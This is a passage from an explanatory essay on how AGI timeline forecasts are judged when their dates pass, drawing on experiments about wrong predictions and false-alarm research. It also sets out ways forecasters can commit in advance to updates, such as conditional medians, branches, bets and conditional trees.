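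So an AGI forecaster can probably publish an 80% interval without losing the audience. Ord's preferred summary, "we don't know", is riskier because it sounds like the "not sure" that people marked down, even though he has a full distribution to back it up. Most of these judgements also came before anybody knew the result, so they show that people will accept uncertainty when deciding what to believe, but not that they will remember it after the date has passed.

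Gaertig and Simmons review earlier work which found that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily check who was right. People must wait years to check an AGI forecast, so a forecaster who names a firm year may win more attention at first but lose more credibility later.

### When people forgive a wrong prediction

People sometimes prefer a forecaster who was wrong. In San Diego, 105 students imagined two classmates predicting the height of the next person to enter the room. One said under 6 feet 8 inches and the other said over. The person was 6 feet 7. The students chose the better predictor, and 56% picked the one who had said "over". That fell to almost 40% when they also had to explain their choice. When the researchers changed the heights to 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 7, few students chose the one who was wrong.

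The same happened with earthquakes. Another 113 students compared two theories about a place where only one earthquake in 1,000 measured above 6.0. One theory had predicted an earthquake above 6.0 on a particular day, and the other had predicted one below 6.0. The largest that day measured 5.9. Among students who didn't have to explain themselves, 54% thought the theory that had predicted an earthquake above 6.0 was more likely to be true, even though it had missed.

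It can be rational to favour a bold theory that narrowly misses over a safe one that is right. If the bold theory gave most of its probability to earthquakes around magnitude 6 or 7, and the safe one spread its probability over everything below 6.0, the bold theory could have given a higher probability to 5.9. Likewise, if AGI arrives a year after a forecaster's median, the evidence will favour that forecaster over someone who expected it in 2070. Who made the prediction may matter as well. *Wrong prediction by experts provide more support than that by novices* (Nakamura, 2010) reports the effect its title describes.

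But nobody can make that comparison on the day the median passes. The students knew that the person was 6 feet 7, whereas on 1 January 2029 nobody will know whether AGI is one year away or 40. People can judge the forecast only by progress so far. If AI is doing most AI research by then, a forecast of AGI by 2028 may look like a narrow miss. If progress has stalled, the same forecast will look foolish, although its author gave the same probability in both cases.

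### What a scoreboard leaves out

Public scoreboards formalize the habit of scoring forecasts as right or wrong. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, labels each entry with a status such as "hit", "missed" or "pending". The site records how it will grade each claim, links to dated evidence, and has two AI models check the verdicts blind, but it doesn't state how likely each forecaster thought the event was.

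A scoreboard that ignores probabilities can count the worse-scoring forecast as a hit, as the site's one hit shows. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with correctly predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But when he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared forecasts, Yudkowsky had committed only to a chance above 16%, and Christiano to one below 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for coming closer than Christiano. At 16%, however, his log-score penalty would be 2.6 bits, while a forecaster whose median passes takes a penalty of only 1 bit.

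Graders can also score a different claim from the one the forecaster made. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger grades this forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and marks it as missed because their number in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That is a fair grade for his advice, but it doesn't settle whether AI was better at reading scans.

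The hit rate is hard to interpret too, because the Olympiad medal was the site's only success.

That was the only one of the site's five settled forecasts to come true. If all five forecasters had given their events a 50% chance, and the events were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of one hit or none. Elon Musk and Sam Altman sounded more confident than 50%, so they probably were overconfident, but the hit rate can't show it. The site's pending entries include Metaculus' forecast of weakly general AI, with a target year of 2028. If 2028 is the median and it passes without such an AI, the site will give the forecast the same red stamp, though passing a median is a much milder miss than failing a confident prediction.

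### What does a miss cost?

A forecaster who seems to have missed may lose influence as well as reputation. Dietvorst notes from his own earlier work that people sometimes abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when that costs them money. For AGI, the usual worry is that people who hear it could be dangerous and close may ignore the next warning if the date passes without it. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

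Tornado warnings are the best place to look for the effects of false alarms, because about three quarters of US tornado warnings are false. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths from tornadoes and 14–32% more injuries. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict how many false alarms its residents thought there were.

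A 2019 study by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern US, found no such effect. The local false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people would take shelter, and those who believed false alarms were more common said they were more likely to do so. I would put more weight on the casualties, because they reflect what people did rather than what they say, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect how many people die.

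People can lose trust in a forecaster without becoming less careful. After the lava had gone further than the volcanologist thought likely, participants in Jenkins and colleagues' first experiment trusted the volcanologist less but were more inclined to evacuate the next time. Participants in the other two experiments were willing to pay more for insurance. But in these experiments an unlikely disaster happened, which teaches people to fear the hazard. If people are warned of a disaster that doesn't happen, they could come to fear the hazard less.

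False alarms about AGI could damage trust more or less than false alarms about tornadoes. A tornado warning ends within an hour or so, and real tornadoes regularly remind people why the warnings exist. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so there would be no such reminder to restore trust after several forecast dates had passed. But AI keeps changing while people wait, and someone who watches it prove famous theorems may take the next warning seriously even if they remember the last date as a mistake.

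### No one has tested an open-ended date

In the experiments where people judged a forecast or decision after the event, they knew the outcome, such as a flood reaching 8 km, a patient dying or a stock failing to rise. When an AGI median passes without AGI, half of the forecast's probability is still unresolved. Teigen and colleagues note that little is known about how people judge forecasts with only one limit, such as "at least 4 km". An AGI forecast of "by 2028" also has only one limit.

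Apart from geologist A's 50% range, the misses above also mostly involved less likely outcomes, to which the forecaster had given 20–30%. The log score penalty is 1.7 to 2.3 bits for those outcomes and 1 bit for a passed median, so people may judge a passed median less harshly than the experiments suggest. They may also judge it more harshly, because participants always read the whole forecast a few minutes before judging it, while newspaper readers may have seen only a year, three years earlier.

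AGI forecasters also revise their dates while people wait, which no adviser in these experiments did. Readers could see a revision as honest updating or as an attempt to escape a miss. The reaction to Kokotajlo's revised dates in January 2026 suggests that many journalists leaned towards the second view, but this evidence covers only one forecaster and one week of news.

There seems to be no experiment that tests this directly, though one would be easy to run. Using the same probability curve, researchers could tell some people that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, others that it will probably arrive between 2027 and 2050, and others simply that it will arrive in 2028. Everyone would then read that 2028 had ended without AGI and rate how right the forecaster had been. To separate bias from reasonable doubt, another group would rate a rival who had given AGI a 5% chance by 2028. If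 people had trusted the two forecasters equally, it would be reasonable for their trust in the first to fall from 50% to about 34%. Any further loss would need a psychological explanation.

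## How can forecasters say in advance how they will update?

A forecaster who moves a median date shortly before or after it passes can seem to be avoiding a miss. They can defend the change better if, before the outcome was known, they published a rule for how the forecast would change if they did or didn't observe a particular development. Some rules need only the original probability curve. Others commit the forecaster to a new number for each possible result, which is more informative but harder to write.

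### Rules that need only the curve

The simplest way is to publish the conditional median beside the median. Someone with the example forecast would write "year 6, or year 14 if AGI hasn't arrived by year 6", taking the later date from the 75th percentile of the same curve. This commits them to moving the median eight years later if year 6 passes without AGI and nothing else has changed. It also shows readers early on how far the forecast extends past its median. Someone with a narrow normal curve around year 6 would write "year 7.3" instead of "year 14".

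But something else always changes, as it did for Kokotajlo in early 2026. By the time a median set six years ahead has passed, the forecaster will have seen enough other news to justify almost any new date. The rule still helps if they then publish the median their old curve implied given that AGI had not arrived, the median they now hold, and the evidence behind the difference.

A stricter rule names the date at which the forecaster will call the model wrong if AGI hasn't arrived. This is often a weak commitment for a whole forecast, because the 90th percentile date can be decades away. It works better for a single model within the forecast. The earlier forecaster puts a weight of 4/7, or 57%, on a fast model that gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by year 14, and the rest on a slow model that gives it 25%. If year 14 passes without AGI, the forecast as a whole isn't refuted, because it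 left 35% for later dates. But the weight on the fast model will have fallen to 8%, so the forecaster can promise in advance to give up that model then.

Forecasters who promise in advance how they will update can still quietly break the promise by keeping the fast model's name and changing its parameters, as most of the scientists did after the Parkfield earthquake prediction failed. The promise also has to come from the forecaster. Greenblatt chose July 2027 as the date for judging Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI, but his choice doesn't commit anyone at Anthropic to updating then.

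### Predictions with earlier deadlines

Dated interim predictions let people judge a forecast before its main date. *AI 2027* included many. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published almost none, and wrote in a Redwood Research post that he would keep more trust in the company's view if it made such predictions and admitted which ones failed.

Todd's 2025 article shows that interim predictions can test different parts of an argument. Todd claimed that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that turns models into agents. That claim has held up so far, but the benchmark scores he forecast for the end of 2026 were too low. If he had published only the scores, a critic could have concluded that he misunderstood what was driving progress.

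An interim prediction commits a forecaster to a change of mind only if they say what a hit or a miss would mean. Greenblatt had done part of this for 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled finding some arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. If they had been right, AI might have had a time horizon of eight hours by August, but it didn't. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up without a large jump. He roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years.

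### What an indicator does to a forecast

A branch goes further than an interim prediction because it states the new forecast for each result. Suppose the forecaster with the fast and slow models thinks an indicator has a 70% chance of appearing by year 3 if the fast model is right and a 20% chance if the slow one is. Suppose also that, within each model, whether the indicator appears doesn't change the forecast of when AGI will arrive.

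The chance that the indicator appears is (4/7 × 0.7) + (3/7 × 0.2), or 49%. If it does, the weight on the fast model rises to (4/7 × 0.7) / 0.486, or 82%. The chance of AGI by year 6 is then 82% of 80% plus 18% of 10%, which is 68%. If the indicator doesn't appear, the same steps give 33%.

| Result at year 3 | Chance of this result | Weight on the fast model | Chance of AGI by year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
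| Indicator appears | 49% | 82% | 68% |
| Indicator doesn't appear | 51% | 33% | 33% |
| Weighted average | | 57% | 50% |

The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the 50% that the forecaster started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this constraint conservation of expected evidence in a 2007 blog post. It follows from the rules of probability, because the chance of AGI is the chance that AGI arrives and the indicator appears plus the chance that AGI arrives and the indicator doesn't appear. A forecaster who would raise their probability if the indicator appeared would therefore have to lower it if the indicator didn't appear.

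A forecaster may update by different amounts depending on whether an event happens. If a forecaster at 50% would move to 95% after a surprise they thought only 4% likely, its absence should lower their forecast only to about 48%. Almost nobody announces a two-point update, so a forecaster who publishes the large update can easily forget to publish the small one.

The forecaster at year 3 will usually also have the evidence that AGI hasn't arrived. Suppose the fast model gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by year 3 and the slow model gives it 5%, which combine to 25%, as in the example forecast. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of AGI by year 6 is 51% if the indicator has appeared and 20% if it hasn't. The weighted average of these is the 33% that elapsed time alone would give. A forecaster should publish the 51% and the 20%, because those are the numbers they will be held to at year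 3. The earlier 68% and 33% include cases in which AGI arrives before year 3.

The indicator is useful only because its probability differs between the two models. If it had a 60% chance of appearing even under the slow model, the forecast would move from 50% to 53% with the indicator or 45% without it, which is hardly worth announcing. Many AI benchmarks are probably indicators of this kind.

### Predictable updating

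In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that many people expect to be much more worried about AI once they can see very capable systems up close, but aren't that worried now. If they really expect this, they should already be more worried. Part of his explanation for the gap is that people react more weakly to an abstract argument, even one they accept, than to something in front of them.

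The same reasoning limits how forecasters can expect their own AGI dates to change. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 can't put more than a 20% chance on later raising that estimate to 50%, because 20% of 50% already accounts for the whole 10%.

When Mowshowitz wrote that people's updates after METR's November assessment were overdue, he was accusing them of predictable updating. This is hard to prove against any one person, because someone who had honestly thought such a result very unlikely would have been right to update a lot when it came. A branch published before the assessment would have shown which kind of update it was.

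### Greenblatt's branches for 2026

In late 2025, Greenblatt published what seems to be the most detailed set of branches by any AGI forecaster. They start from his timeline for 2026 if Anthropic were right. By June 2026 on that timeline, AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive. It would succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take employees two weeks, and nearly always at those that take a day or two. It would also usually complete hard, self-contained jobs, such as writing efficient software to run the DeepSeek V3 model on Amazon's Trainium chips.

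He himself expected progress to be three or four times slower. His median forecast for the end of the year was a speedup of 1.75 times and AI that could typically complete tasks that take nearly a day.

| What 2026 looks like | Greenblatt's own update | How he thought Anthropic should update |
|---|---|---|
| On the fast timeline through June: engineers about 3 times as fast, multi-week tasks usually completed | Median for full automation of AI research moves to around mid-2029 | Somewhat more confident |
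| Faster than he expected, but slower than the fast timeline | Earlier dates, and more trust that current methods will reach powerful AI | Probably later dates |
| About as he expected | Slightly later dates, and a lower chance of full automation before 2029 | Admit the prediction was wrong, and rely more on trends |
| Slower than he expected | Later dates, and a higher chance that powerful AI is a long way off | Later dates, by more than his own |

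In the first branch, he would also give a 20% chance to full automation of AI research before May 2027. He would put the chance of powerful AI at 15% by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. He would also expect AI to be speeding up engineers more than tenfold by the end of 2026. He warned that all of these numbers were guesses and that the exact update would depend on other details.

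In the second branch, progress is faster than Greenblatt expected but too slow for Anthropic's forecast, so he should move his forecast earlier and the company should move its forecast later. Their forecasts would then be closer together, as should happen when people with different forecasts see the same evidence.

In the third branch, Greenblatt says he would move his dates slightly later even if exactly what he expected came true. This follows from conservation of expected evidence. His forecast included a small chance of much faster progress, which would have moved his dates much earlier. A year without such progress removes some of that chance, so his dates have to move slightly later to balance it.

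We can check the first branch in the same way. Greenblatt's starting probability for powerful AI by early 2027 was 6%, and the branch would raise it to 15%. He couldn't have given the branch more than a 40% chance, because 40% of 15% is already 6%. If he gave it 10%, his probability in the other three branches should average 5%. He never published the chance of each branch, so nobody can tell whether his numbers add up. He also gave no updated probabilities for the other three, so if June 2026 fell short of the fast timeline, he had committed only to the direction of his update.

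### What happened by June 2026

Greenblatt updated in April instead of waiting for June. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reported that he had almost doubled his chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, after several new models in a row beat his expectations. His median for parity, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2031. An AI company reaches parity when it would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for full automation was therefore no earlier than 2031, well after the mid-2029 date in his fast branch.

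That month Greenblatt published another conditional forecast. Anthropic had reported a survey suggesting that Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, made its technical staff about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that he didn't believe this, but that if he did, his median for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. He estimated a speedup of about 1.55 times for all work at the company and 1.75 times for research engineering. He had expected engineers to reach 1.75 at the end of the year, but by his estimate they reached it in April. The fast timeline had a speedup of 1.8 in March, so engineers were very close to it.

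The readings closest to June were all over the place. In a note dated 8 July, METR (2026) got a speedup for Anthropic's researchers of 2.3 to 2.7 under one set of assumptions. METR also listed reasons why this could be too high:

- AI may write longer code than people do for the same result.
- Much of the extra code may be barely useful, because nobody would have bothered to write it before.
- Researchers may be producing code for fun that adds little to their research.

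Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* gave a larger figure, with engineers contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. The lowest figure was Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research and development labour as a whole, which AI Futures Project cited in August without saying when he had made it. His figure for engineers alone would have been somewhat higher.

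By those numbers, June probably fell in the second branch, faster than he had expected but short of threefold. The other half of the condition also looks unmet. AI could complete software projects that take people months if the results were easy to check, but Greenblatt thought its time horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. He doesn't seem to have published which branch he thinks June fell in. Under the second branch he would move his dates earlier, and he had already done that in April.

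The evidence that arrived in November fits the fast branch better. In that branch, Greenblatt had expected the speedup for engineers to pass tenfold by the end of the year. Cotra's rough estimate of the speedup for Anthropic's researchers, which Greenblatt helped to model, was also about tenfold, though the two figures measure different things. Either the speedup grew enormously in a few months, the estimates made around June were too low, or the November estimate was too high. If Greenblatt had applied his rule in June using the best estimate available, he could easily have picked the wrong branch.

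The AI Futures Project kept only the runs of its model that matched METR's estimate for November. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved later than February 2027, because growth between the two readings was slower than in most of the runs they had kept. So a branch with two dated readings would be better than one with a single threshold, because it would also capture how fast the indicator is moving.

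### Revisions on a schedule

Some forecasters commit to a timetable instead. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project announced a tentative plan to update its forecasts every quarter. Forecasters on a timetable can still reach any conclusion, but they have to publish even when the news is dull or embarrassing, so readers have less reason to suspect them of revising only when it suits them.

Large news can also arrive mid-quarter. The group published its August and November revisions between quarters, as "Q2.5" and "Q3.5" updates. Frequent revisions give journalists more changes to report, many of them small. A forecaster can move a long way in steps that each seem too small to need explaining, so it helps to compare every revision with the original forecast as well as with the last one.

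### Bets

If a forecaster and a critic bet at even odds on whether AGI will arrive by the median date, the forecaster loses money if it doesn't and the critic loses money if it does. The bet also shows whether the forecaster believes the published median, because someone who privately gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then would expect to lose money at even odds. To bet, both sides must agree on resolution criteria, which many forecasts lack.

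Ordinary bets work badly for people who expect AGI soon, because money may matter much less to them after it arrives, but they can be paid first instead. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not destroyed the world by January 2030. The bet was about extinction, but the same arrangement could work for AGI dates. At a real interest rate of 3%, Yudkowsky would repay about $147 on a 13-year loan of $100, so the bet is a good deal for him only if he thinks there is at least a 27% chance that he won't have to repay the $200.

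Forecasters can also bet on milestones on the way to AGI. In 2022, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, bet against people with short timelines on a set of AI milestones due by 2026. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years early, because he had come to think he would probably lose. His concession was a public update that cost him money. But a bet doesn't oblige the loser to change their mind, and many people would willingly lose a few hundred dollars rather than give up a view they have built a career on.

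### Conditional trees

Greenblatt chose his own indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding good ones, described in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Interviewers start from a distant question and ask an expert which nearer events would most change their answer. Each event becomes a fork in a tree. The expert estimates the probability of each branch and answers the distant question again, assuming that branch happens. Greenblatt's scheme lacked these branch probabilities. With them, anyone can check that the weighted average of the new answers equals the original one.

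The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and drew 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their views. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But eight people is a very small sample, and people may be bad at predicting their own updates.

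Even a well-chosen question may not settle much. In another of the institute's studies that year, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger worked together to find near-term events that would bring their views closer. One of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Each yes-or-no indicator added to a tree also doubles the number of combinations, so ten indicators allow 1,024. That is too many to think through carefully, so a usable tree has to stop at two or three forks and ignore much of what could happen.

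### What can go wrong with an announced rule?

A forecaster's list of evidence to watch for may leave out the evidence that matters most. Greenblatt's branches were about how much AI would speed up engineers and how long its tasks would be, but he changed his mind in early 2026 partly because of something more specific. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. His forecast was also unstable. Redwood Research records that he had moved his dates moderately later in a single week just by thinking about them more.

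A forecaster shouldn't ignore evidence that their update rule doesn't cover. They can treat it as a separate update and explain it. Greenblatt did this well when he said which estimate he had got wrong and by how much. Conservation of expected evidence applies to unforeseen evidence too, so a forecaster who expects surprises mostly in one direction should move in that direction now.

Most people will never read a forecaster's rule for updating. Greenblatt's numbers for the fast branch came near the end of a very long post, and newspapers overlooked even the later medians behind *AI 2027*. The best remedy is probably for forecasters to put the updated date in the same sentence as the original, so that anyone who quotes only one has to cut the other. An obscure rule is still useful, because a critic who finds it can point out when the forecaster has moved too little, as Tetlock's hedgehogs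 did.

Indicators can also become targets. AI companies can train directly on tasks that are easy to check, and Greenblatt thinks this is part of why AI got so far ahead on them. An indicator based on such tasks could therefore appear on time even if the slow model is right. Lines of code would be an even worse indicator if companies paid staff by them, although Anthropic denies rewarding people for this. Forecasters have to allow for targeting by giving the indicator a higher chance of appearing under the slow model, which makes it less informative.

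The company being measured may also control the evidence, as Anthropic did with its redactions, though METR could at least disclose when its conclusions depended on redacted material. Companies may have reasons to avoid a threshold as well as to reach one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. According to Cotra, the company told investors shortly before METR's assessment that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but she thought METR's findings showed that it already had. So who decides whether an indicator has appeared matters as much as where the threshold is.

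Even an update announced in advance can look like a retreat. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier and subtitled the announcement "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The group apparently felt that people had taken its previous move as an admission of failure. Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters lose less credibility when they announce a revision in advance, and the experiments on ranges and numerical probabilities suggest that careful wording helps only a little. Still, a rule stated in advance gives fair-minded readers a way to tell an update from an excuse.

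### A statement a forecaster could publish

The forecaster with the fast and slow models could state most of these rules in a few paragraphs. The version below sets year 0 at the start of 2027 and assumes that their overall forecast reaches 75% at year 25.

> By AGI I mean AI that is at least as good as top human ...
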